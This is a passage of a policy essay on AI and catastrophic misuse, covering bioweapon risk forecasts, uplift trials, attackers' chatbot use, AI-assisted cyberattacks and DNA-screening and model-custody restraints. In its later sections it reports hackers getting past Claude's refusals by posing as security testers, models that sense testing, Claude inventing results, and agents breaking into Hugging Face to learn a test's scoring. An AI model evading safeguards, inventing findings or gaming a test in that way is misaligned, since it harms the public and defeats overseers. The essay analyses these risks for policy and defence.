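In the simulations, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000 (interval 206,000 to 4.87 million). The yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent (interval 0.15 to 12.75 per cent), and median deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped find more dangerous viruses, he estimates a risk of 1.3 per cent and 52,000 deaths a year.

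A yearly risk of 1.05 per cent means about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade. Across the interval, the chance per decade ranges from 1.5 to 74 per cent. The model is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting when an attack will happen.

Capability and propensity interact strongly in this estimate. Raising only science graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent leaves median deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their propensity to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both takes median deaths above 100,000 a year.

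### How far other forecasters agree

Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's. They put the yearly risk at 0.1 per cent today (interval 0.01 to 1 per cent) and 0.6 per cent with AI help (0.1 to 3.3 per cent). Their estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The six specialists expected the number of capable people to grow from 75,000 to 350,000, a much smaller increase than Righetti expected.

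Although the medians were similar, the reviewers disagreed a lot, and some of their ranges for the same input did not overlap. The reviewers had also read a draft with his numbers and reasoning before giving their own, which probably moved their answers closer to his.

A larger survey from 2025 avoids that problem because its respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates. Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. According to Righetti, their median estimate of the yearly risk on the closest comparable questions was about 0.3 per cent, rising to about 2 per cent with similar AI help. He suggests their starting figure was higher than his partly because they included epidemics caused by laboratory accidents.

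The two sets of forecasts are not fully independent, because he based some of his inputs on other answers from the survey. Still, all three groups expect AI help of this kind to multiply the risk by roughly six or seven. They agree more about this multiplier than about the baseline risk.

### Why PhDs are likelier to try

Amodei suspects that ability and murderous motive are negatively correlated. Righetti assumes nearly the reverse, with PhDs ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt this kind of attack and thirty times as likely as everyone else.

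The two views are compatible. Amodei is writing about the wish to kill huge numbers of people, whereas radicalisation in the model combines that wish with the choice of a particular weapon. PhDs are more aware that a virus is an option and more likely to succeed with one, which affects their choice of weapon but not their wish to kill. Suppose they were a tenth as likely as untrained people to want mass death, but 300 times as likely to choose a virus if they did. They would still be 30 times as likely to attempt an attack with one.

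Some reviewers were not convinced. One assumed that people with technical degrees would radicalise less because they tend to be better off and less prone to religious extremism, and three others argued along similar lines. Two took the opposite view. Gambetta and Hertog found many engineers among violent Islamists, which counts against the point about religion, although their finding may not apply to biologists.

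This assumption makes the risk today higher but the effect of AI smaller. If all three groups had the same propensity and AI left it unchanged, the risk would grow in proportion to the number of capable people, almost twelvefold on the best guesses. If Righetti's propensities are held constant, the risk grows a little over fourfold, from 0.15 to 0.68 per cent, because most of the newly capable people come from groups he considers less likely to try. His assumption that AI would double propensity in those groups raises the risk further, to about 1.1 per cent.

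AI that helped only experts would also raise the risk substantially. If it doubled laboratory success for PhDs alone, the number of capable people would grow by only a fifth, but the risk would rise from 0.15 to 0.27 per cent.

### How long attackers keep trying

Most people who start a difficult project give up. Righetti estimates what share of those who spend one month on a biological weapon would continue for longer:

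| Time spent | Share still trying | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | |
| 3 months | 32% | 20–60% |
| 6 months | 16% | 7–40% |
| 12 months | 8% | 2–30% |
| 24 months | 4% | 1–20% |

The curve puts the share of people still trying after t months at roughly 1/t, so the share halves each time t doubles. Past bomb plots and biological plots suggest that between 5 and 45 per cent would last a year. The median answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey was about 5 per cent. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

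In the model, perseverance helps to determine laboratory success and is not a separate factor. The median survey respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after twelve. About 63 per cent of the expected successes would come from the few people who work for at least a year, and 85 per cent from people who work for at least six months.

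For many more novices to succeed, AI would therefore have to help them within the first three to six months. An AI that only improved the odds of people who had already worked for a year would reach 8 per cent of those who start, while one that let novices finish in three months would reach 32 per cent.

This quantifies Amodei's concession that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for such a project. About eleven in twelve of the people who start lose patience and quit within a year, a real restraint but a modest one compared with how few people start at all. This restraint may also weaken, because although Righetti gives all three groups the same curve, people who expect to succeed may keep going for longer, and an AI that solved each problem as it arose could give them that expectation.

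### What the trials have found

The scenario assumes a large *uplift*, which is how much using AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a baseline such as internet search. The best direct evidence on uplift comes from a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues at the non-profit Active Site published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks. Some could use leading AI models from mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off, while the rest had only the internet.

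Of the participants with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant. Transformer reports that participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a standard calculation puts the true effect somewhere between a loss of about ten percentage points and a gain of about seven. The trial is therefore evidence against a ten-point gain from those models, but it could have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant. Because the participants were novices, the trial provides little evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists, and developers have released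 much more capable models since.

AI seems to help more with planning. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude, the company's AI model, without its safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans written with Claude 4 models and found far fewer critical errors in them. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, found no significant difference.

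Anthropic acknowledges that a good plan is still a long way from a weapon, and that the trial did not test practical skill, access to materials or persistence. In 2024 the company had run a small laboratory pilot, with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and found no uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. Such a small, basic pilot is weak evidence for that, and in the much larger Active Site trial more than nine in ten novices failed to complete the core tasks.

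AI models do far better when they only have to give advice. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, the non-profit that introduced the test, told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because nobody can hold all the scattered pieces in mind without years of experience. An AI model can hold all of them at once. If he is right, written advice can replace some of what looked like practical skill, but the Active Site result suggests it does not replace enough for most beginners.

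Other tests suggest that AI helps experts more than novices. Google and Anthropic asked specialists to try to get help with biological threats from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Transformer reported that the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, because their answers flattered the user, left out details and showed poor strategic judgement. AI at that stage was therefore raising the success of Righetti's first group more than that of the others.

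### The developers' own assessments

AI developers became more worried between early 2025 and early 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter protections as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop biological weapons. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

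In February 2026 Anthropic applied the same level of protection to Claude Opus 4.6, this time because of abilities the model had demonstrated. But the company said, as Transformer reports, that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world. Evaluation is also harder because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

These statements are evidence that the companies' tests could no longer rule out serious uplift, but they don't establish a ten-point gain in the laboratory. Both companies have since released more capable models, so these assessments probably understate what AI can do now.

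### The case from the laboratory

The biosecurity practitioners Olvera interviewed were less worried about the near future than many AI researchers. She thinks AI researchers start by looking for steps in making a weapon where AI could help, while practitioners start by asking which steps limit success. In her view, biological weapons are rare because they are hard to make and are bad weapons for almost any purpose.

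Estimates of how hard biological weapons are to make vary. Sharkey and Montague used different conditions for who counts as capable of making them, so one counted 6,000 to 10,000 Americans in universities and the other counted 40 to 70 in the whole country.

Sharkey started with about 100,000 academic staff and doctoral students. He estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 of them had the necessary skills and equipment, and that about a third of those could work out the right approach from published research.

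Montague started with a larger group that included people in industry. He assumed that one in ten had the knowledge for an especially difficult step, that one in ten laboratories had the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for the several hundred days the project would take. Together, these conditions leave one person in 10,000.

Without the condition about supervision, Montague's figure would be 4,000 to 7,000 people, close to Sharkey's. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether colleagues would notice, although they also disagreed about the difficult step. AI could supply missing knowledge but not a year alone in a laboratory. If it gave everyone the knowledge for the difficult step, Montague's figure would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700.

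Righetti is much less optimistic about this restraint. He gives PhDs who succeed in the laboratory a 65 per cent chance of overcoming every other obstacle, including detection. His figure and Montague's are not directly comparable, because Righetti's attackers buy their own equipment, while Montague's seem to depend on an employer's. But if Montague is closer to the truth, the model greatly overstates the number of capable experts.

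Olvera also argues that attackers will keep to familiar weapons. For almost any aim, she writes, bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker and easier to control than biological weapons.

Amodei replies that people who want to kill as many others as possible will still think of biology. Righetti adds that lone actors may worry less about killing their own side, since they have fewer allies to protect. Some might also choose a biological weapon because it would be new and shocking. Götting told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of such attacks less well than the laboratory work, so AI might help in ways that most tests do not measure.

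Another reply is that the model already allows for how unattractive the weapon is. It assumes that, even with AI help, only one science graduate in about 17 million would try in a given year. The practitioners may think the true figure is lower, and Righetti's wide ranges allow for that. Dividing every group's propensity by ten would reduce the yearly risk of an epidemic with AI help to about 0.1 per cent, less than his estimate for today, while multiplying it by ten would raise the risk to about 11 per cent.

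## What hostile people have done with AI so far

There are so few cases of people trying to start an epidemic that Righetti had to estimate how many would try. There are more cases of people using AI for ordinary violence and crime, and these give some idea of who turns to AI for help and how much difference it makes.

### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, killed himself in a rented Tesla outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded moments later. OPB's *The soldier who died in Cybertruck explosion* (2025) reports that he had post-traumatic stress disorder and that the FBI regarded the case as a suicide. In a letter he called the explosion a "wakeup call" for Americans.

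Police found that the suspect in the Tesla explosion outside the Trump Hotel had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about explosives and the law on fireworks. The local sheriff called this use of AI a "game-changer", according to TIME's *Police Say Suspect in Tesla Explosion Outside Trump Hotel Used AI*. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given only already public information, along with warnings against illegal activity.

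AI does not seem to have made Livelsberger much more dangerous. The blast injured six or seven people and hardly damaged the hotel. In MPR News' *Soldier shot self in head before Cybertruck exploded* (2025), a federal explosives official says the device was less sophisticated than he would expect from someone with his military experience. Nobody knows what Livelsberger would have built without ChatGPT, but he had been a soldier since 2006 and probably knew more about explosives than most people who might ask a chatbot.

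His intentions are also unclear. He wrote that he did not mean to kill anyone else, but the sheriff thought he had probably planned a more damaging attack. According to the final police report, which Fox News saw, the attack was premeditated and could have caused mass casualties.

### The Palm Springs bombing

Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. He was the only person to die, and The Week's *Bombing of fertility clinic blamed on 'antinatalist'* reports four injuries. The clinic was closed that day, and its embryos survived.

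Records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions, according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. But prosecutors attribute much more of the preparation to Daniel Park, whom they accused of sending Bartkus large quantities of a chemical used in explosives. Park also stayed with Bartkus for two weeks in early 2025, and the two ran experiments in a garage.

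Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*, report that Park started buying the chemical in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI conversation was in January 2025, three days before Park's visit. The chatbot may have helped with the design, but the announcement of the charges contains no claim that it made the bomb more powerful. According to prosecutors, Bartkus got his materials and at least some of his practical help from another person.

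Bartkus's case is also evidence that some people are hostile to human life as such and act on that hostility. He believed that nobody should be born without consent and that non-existence is best. According to Jezebel, a website that the FBI believes he created gave his end goal as "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no non-state actor that had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism, but Bartkus's beliefs were arguably close to it.

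His choice of target makes him a less clear example of someone who wanted everyone dead. He attacked a closed clinic, where he was unlikely to kill many people but which was an obvious symbol of procreation. He may have cared more about preventing births than about killing people, or he may have chosen the clinic because it was within reach.

Through online forums, he found a partner, Park, who shared his views. Park's public appeal for more anti-natalists in March 2025 drew no public replies. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual therefore probably includes some people, but one bomber and one alleged accomplice are too few to show whether it is closer to one person in a million or one in a billion.

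### Deadlier attacks

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot dead eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its automated system flagged descriptions of gun violence. According to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders saw no "credible and imminent" risk.

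She then used a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes conversations in which ChatGPT gave her advice about firearms and discussed mass shootings with her. In October 2026 the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant, an American whom prosecutors accuse of giving her advice and money during the six months before the attack. He has pleaded not guilty. If the accusations in both cases are true, neither Bartkus nor Van Rootselaar used AI as a substitute for an accomplice.

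Two other attacks killed people in 2025. In April, a shooting at Florida State University killed two people, and Florida's attorney general says ChatGPT advised the accused on when and where he would find the most people. Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026) reports that the state has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which denies responsibility for the crime. In November, a car bomb killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, links the bombing to an al-Qaeda-aligned group whose engineer had done research with ChatGPT and YouTube. It is hard to tell what help ChatGPT gave beyond what the YouTube videos provided.

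By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had identified 30 cases of AI assistance with terrorism, in which more than 70 people died, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The death toll includes everyone killed in these attacks, however little AI contributed, so it is not an estimate of the deaths AI caused. The average was between two and three deaths per case, while the lorry driver in Nice killed 86 people in 2016 without help from AI.

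OpenAI sent law enforcement more than 200 referrals about credible and imminent attack planning in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, if the figure in HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* is right. These referrals suggest that violent people often talk to chatbots about their plans. They do not show how many of those people would have attacked, and their number depends partly on how readily the company reports people.

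AI may affect motive as well as capability. Violence-prevention specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots can speed up violent thinking as well as planning, and that getting technical answers makes some people feel powerful. If so, AI could increase the number of people who want to attack, which the calculations of Amodei's argument held constant. Individual cases cannot establish this, because someone already planning violence has a reason to seek out a chatbot. One specialist also warned that a shooter's motives usually have several sources.

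### Organised groups

In July 2025, Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, said that without further evidence of its use, the threat from generative AI was "purely theoretical". Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reports that he expected any gains to be incremental and to help lone attackers more than organised groups.

Research on Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has since challenged part of that view. Cambridge researcher Antonia Jülich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They told her that both factions had set up AI units, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Members used chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and study failed operations. One former commander said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If he is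 right, AI can spare a group some of the practical learning that makes working with weapons so difficult.

This evidence comes from former members' memories, and nobody has measured how many more people the group killed because of AI. Some of the companies also dispute the importance of the evidence. tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje* reports that Google found its model's answers not specific enough to enable real misuse, and that Meta said the research mostly concerned older versions of its models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient, but that there is limited evidence of a significant gain in operational capability. Jülich would agree that the gains have been incremental so far, but she thinks they can add up to new capabilities, such as using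 armed drones.

A case from Yemen is better evidence that AI can replace skilled helpers. Anthropic found that a cell in the north of the country had used Claude to develop software for guided rockets and missiles, work that would otherwise have needed a team of engineers. The Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement that controls territory, were apparently behind the effort, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it foiled Yemini effort to use its AI chatbot*. A lone actor would lack the workshops and protection that such a movement can provide.

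According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, US government investigators bypassed the safeguards of four leading chatbots in covert tests in 2026 and put together largely viable attack plans. The investigators noted that a successful attack would depend on more than information.

### Spies and criminals online

Motives for cyberattack are much more common than motives for terrorism, because governments want secrets and criminals want money. Hackers were already spreading the ability to attack before AI, by sharing and selling their tools. Cyberattacks also don't require a scarce material, as nuclear attacks do, so they are a useful comparison for a world without that protection.

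In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that the company's AI model, Claude, did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The hackers got Claude to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

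People still chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and authorising the attack. Claude also slowed the group down because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. GTG-1002 is weak evidence for that, because it was well funded and professionally run. The estimate of Claude's share of the work also comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

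Criminal cases are better evidence that attackers now need less skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described someone with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Just over two-thirds had used AI to make tools for attacks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that the risk a user posed now depended on how well they could organise AI to carry out an attack, not on their technical skill.

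Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered December 2025 to August 2026. Its cases included Russian-aligned spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, Chinese undergraduates who developed ways to break into software, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. According to CyberScoop's summary of the report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. That is a strong claim to base on these cases, since Anthropic acknowledges that it chose the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. On the other hand, almost none of the cases involved the company's most capable models.

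People still direct most of these operations. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* reports that people mainly set the targets and reviewed the results, while AI agents searched for weaknesses, broke in and stole data. A sophisticated attack is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the person behind it is skilled.

### Why nobody has yet caused mass death

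No publicly known cyberattack has caused mass death. Jülich writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that terrorists' use of AI had not reached a catastrophic level by late 2026. This record is evidence of human restraint only if people had the means to kill on that scale and chose not to.

Criminals who want money have good reasons not to kill. Their victims have to be able to pay, and a large death toll would bring a far more determined police response. These reasons come from the profit motive, so they would not restrain someone like Bartkus. The behaviour of these criminals is therefore weak evidence of how people who want mass death would use the same tools.

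Many of the most skilled operators work for governments, which can punish them for exceeding their orders and must themselves fear retaliation. GTG-1002 was apparently looking for intelligence. Its targets included chemical manufacturers, where sabotage could conceivably kill people, but Anthropic does not identify the companies the group entered or say whether it reached any industrial controls. Leaving those controls alone would be evidence of restraint only if the group had access to them. As AI gives criminals similar abilities, government control will restrain a smaller share of capable attackers.

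Defenders prevent some harm by finding intruders, repairing software and banning accounts. This lowers the attackers' success rate, but it doesn't reveal what they wanted or stop all of them. According to the Bulgarian news article *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове*, the FBI warned in November 2026 that hackers were using AI to automate attacks on organisations in many sectors, including energy and health care. Some of them could get from the first attack to privileged access in under three hours.

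The most important reason is probably that most cyberattacks are a poor way to kill people. Stealing a database or locking a company's files can ruin people without physically hurting them. To kill thousands, an attacker would usually have to make equipment fail dangerously and keep its operators from stopping it or switching to a backup. An attack on a hospital could kill patients, but the harm would not spread from patient to patient as a disease can.

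Even if no one in a large sample of hackers wanted to cause mass death, that would not show that such people are rare enough. Suppose that 832 different people were behind the accounts Anthropic banned, and that none of them had that aim. By the rule of three, the share of similar hackers who do have it could still be as high as 0.36 per cent, or about 1 in 280, far above Bostrom's one in a million.

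The violent attacks are also limited as evidence of restraint. Bartkus and Van Rootselaar used familiar weapons, but there is no evidence that either could have made a biological one, even with AI. Livelsberger may have held back, if he was truthful about not wanting to kill anyone else. If he wasn't, the death toll was small mostly because of how his device worked.

AI can also cause harm that no hostile person intended. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Murderous people are rare, but that would not have prevented the break-in.

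## Which nuclear restraints carry over to AI

The scarcity of fissile material has been the most important restraint on nuclear terrorism. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had enough for a bomb. Guards, the number of helpers a plot needed and many groups' reluctance to kill on that scale also helped prevent attacks. All of these restraints have counterparts for AI, but scarcity carries over poorly.

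| Restraint | What it did in the nuclear case | Nearest counterpart for AI | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Stopped any group from making a bomb, whatever its motives | Advanced chips, which developers need to train a leading model | For training a model, but hardly for copying or running one |
| Other physical inputs | Added workshops, explosives and equipment to what a group needed | Synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment | Partly for biological attacks, but not for cyberattacks |
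| Custody | Kept existing weapons and material behind guards | Secret model weights, refusals, filters and restricted access | Until open-weight models catch up |
| Accomplices | Gave many people the chance to refuse, blunder or inform | Models that refuse and companies that report users | Partly, but not if the attacker uses an altered open model |
| Deterrence | Made governments unwilling to give a bomb away | Punishment of attackers and of careless developers | For states, companies and most organisations, but hardly for suicidal individuals |
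| Supporters' opinion | Discouraged mass killing by groups with a public to please | The same | For organisations that depend on supporters |
| Norms | May have made some groups reluctant, though the evidence is thin | The same, plus developers' norms about what to release | Unclear, and weakest for people who act alone |
| Preference for dependable weapons | Kept most groups to guns and ordinary explosives | The same | Until AI makes other weapons dependable |

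### Copying a model

Stealing uranium reduces the owner's stock, and a bomb uses the uranium up, whereas copying an AI model's parameters, also called its weights, leaves the original in place. The owner may not notice the copying, and further copies cost almost nothing. Nuclear smugglers mostly had grams of material when a bomb needs kilograms, but a single leak of a complete model could supply everyone who wants it.

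Training a leading model is the stage that most resembles enriching uranium. The policy researcher Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the computing clusters needed for this may contain hundreds of thousands of the best AI chips. Few companies can make such chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that are hard to hide from satellites. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests, and concludes that restricting chips would substantially limit what terrorists could do.

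That conclusion holds for terrorists who have to train their own model. Once somebody else has trained one and published the weights, anyone who copies them gets the benefit of all that computing power. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and Toner doubts that export controls could stop anyone from putting eight chips in a basement. A person who wants advice about a weapon needs only one copy, and it can run slowly. A shortage of chips would be more of an obstacle to someone who wanted thousands of AI agents to attack computer networks at once.

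How long a dangerous ability stays out of general reach therefore depends on how soon open-weight models acquire it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines the results of many tests. The gap in scores was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

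The true lag may be longer than Epoch's average. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. If that correction applied in full, the lag would be nearly eight months. Neither analysis measures dangerous abilities directly, and an open model could catch up overall but still lag in virology or hacking. But even eight months is very short compared with the 81 years in which no terrorist group is known to have obtained enough material for a nuclear bomb.

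### Orders for synthetic DNA

A biological attack also needs physical inputs, which an AI model cannot supply by giving advice. Synthetic DNA is among the few that could serve as a chokepoint. A laboratory orders it by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains how the company can compare the sequence with databases of dangerous ones and check whether the customer looks suspicious, then fill, delay or reject the order.

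Synthetic DNA is a weaker chokepoint than fissile material. Governments can lock up plutonium because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for it, but many ordinary laboratories need synthetic DNA. Screening has to catch the very few dangerous orders among many harmless ones without slowing research so much that scientists resist it.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy for synthetic DNA, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that institutions receiving federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must not run any job that an approved screening system has not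 authorised. A federal standards agency will test the suppliers and their screening systems, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so colleagues and managers have a reason to monitor what researchers order.

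The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. It covers only recipients of federal funding, and a later administration could revise it. The US Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bipartisan bill introduced in January, would instead direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. Neither it nor a separate House bill had become law by mid-November. NTI wants Congress to merge the two into a law that covers every supplier selling to American customers.

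Much of the industry supports such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to want a legal requirement, because firms that pay for careful screening now compete with firms that don't. AI companies may also prefer a rule whose costs fall mainly on others.

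Britain has so far issued only guidance, in 2024, but ministers are considering a screening law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. National rules have limited reach because the trade in synthetic nucleic acids is international. ChinaTalk reports that about a third of suppliers are in China and calls for screening to be on the agenda of the AI talks between Washington and Beijing. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that a treaty may not be necessary, because foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep access to the American market.

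### What AI companies can withhold

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers has a form of custody over the model. Users can send requests and receive answers but never get the weights, so they cannot remove the model's trained refusals or switch off the filters that block dangerous answers. The company can also close accounts, report users to the police and reserve some abilities for people it has vetted.

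OpenAI restricted access in this way when it released GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it planned to expand access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

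The restrictions protect the public from misuse of Astra, but not from misuse of an equally capable open-weight model. Astra's release began on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models caught up after the average lag of four months, one would match Astra in early January 2027, or in early May if the lag were eight months. These dates are only illustrative, because the average lag is for general ability and Astra may be further ahead in hacking than in other fields.

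AI safeguards also face many more tests than nuclear guards. Few people seem to have seriously tried to steal fissile material, and those who fail can be arrested or killed. Someone whose request is refused by an AI model can reword it and try again within a minute. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic detected in 2025 got past Claude's refusals by claiming to do legitimate security testing, and American government investigators bypassed the safeguards of four leading chatbots in 2026. Repeated attempts give a company more chances to notice a user, but a banned user may be able to return, as Jesse Van Rootselaar did by opening a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her first.

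Companies must also prevent theft of the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies should be able to keep out well-resourced terrorists and employees who believe that AI ought to be free for all. They consider it implausible to keep out the most capable governments, and warn that trying would drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies rely. They would be more worried if somebody published the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction than if a government stole them. The government would have some of the same reasons to keep the model from terrorists as it has to guard its bombs, but nobody can recall published weights.

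### AI in place of accomplices

A nuclear plot needs enough people that at least one is likely to refuse, make a mistake or talk. AI can reduce that number by supplying expertise and labour. Hendrycks and colleagues expect automated hacking to let individuals cause disruption that previously only governments could cause. In Yemen, a cell used Claude for software work on guided weapons that would otherwise have taken a team of engineers, so it did not have to recruit people who might have warned someone.

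AI can only partly replace accomplices. It can more easily stand in for an adviser or a programmer than for someone who buys chemicals or helps with experiments in a garage. Prosecutors say that Guy Edward Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, had a human partner for both tasks, although Bartkus also consulted a chatbot. Cyberattacks involve fewer physical tasks, so AI should reduce the number of accomplices most in those attacks.

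A model with good safeguards partly restores the lost restraint, because it can refuse to help and the company that owns it can report the attacker. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an attacker needs the model's help with 20 steps, and each step carries a 10 per cent chance that the model refuses or the company notices. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets through all 20 steps about 12 per cent of the time. A plot with 12 human accomplices, each with a 2 per cent chance of giving it away, would stay secret about 78 per cent of the time. In this example, relying on the model is riskier for the attacker than relying on human accomplices.

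However, the chances are probably not independent. A trick that gets past the safeguards at the first step will probably work at the others too, and it may work for other attackers until the company discovers it. A refusal is also less serious than a betrayal, since the attacker can try a different model. Human accomplices have separate consciences and can change their minds at different times, which makes them harder to manage than many copies of the same program.

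An open model that somebody has altered to remove its refusals does not restrain an attacker. It runs on the attacker's own computer, helps with every step it can, and leaves no conversation for a company to report. The attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, so even excellent safeguards at the leading companies will provide little protection against a particular attack once an altered open model can help with it.

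### Why some restraints miss lone actors

Deterrence works best against organisations, which usually have leaders, money and plans that they could lose. A lone actor may have none of these and may intend to die. The threat of prison deters many criminals who work alone, but it could not deter Bartkus, who died in his own attack.

A lone actor also has no supporters to offend and no colleagues to persuade. Norms are easier to enforce inside an organisation, where members can object or leave. Someone who acts alone may also find people online who praise earlier killers.

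If AI increases individuals' abilities more than organisations', a larger share of the people capable of an attack will be beyond these restraints. This would weaken the restraints even if no terrorist group became less cautious. AI may also make punishment less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI-assisted cyberattacks could be harder to trace. Investigators who traced past terrorist attacks mostly did so by identifying known groups, and a lone actor has fewer associates for them to find. The US government took almost seven years to prepare charges against Bruce Ivins over the anthrax letters, although it believed that very few people could have made the spores.

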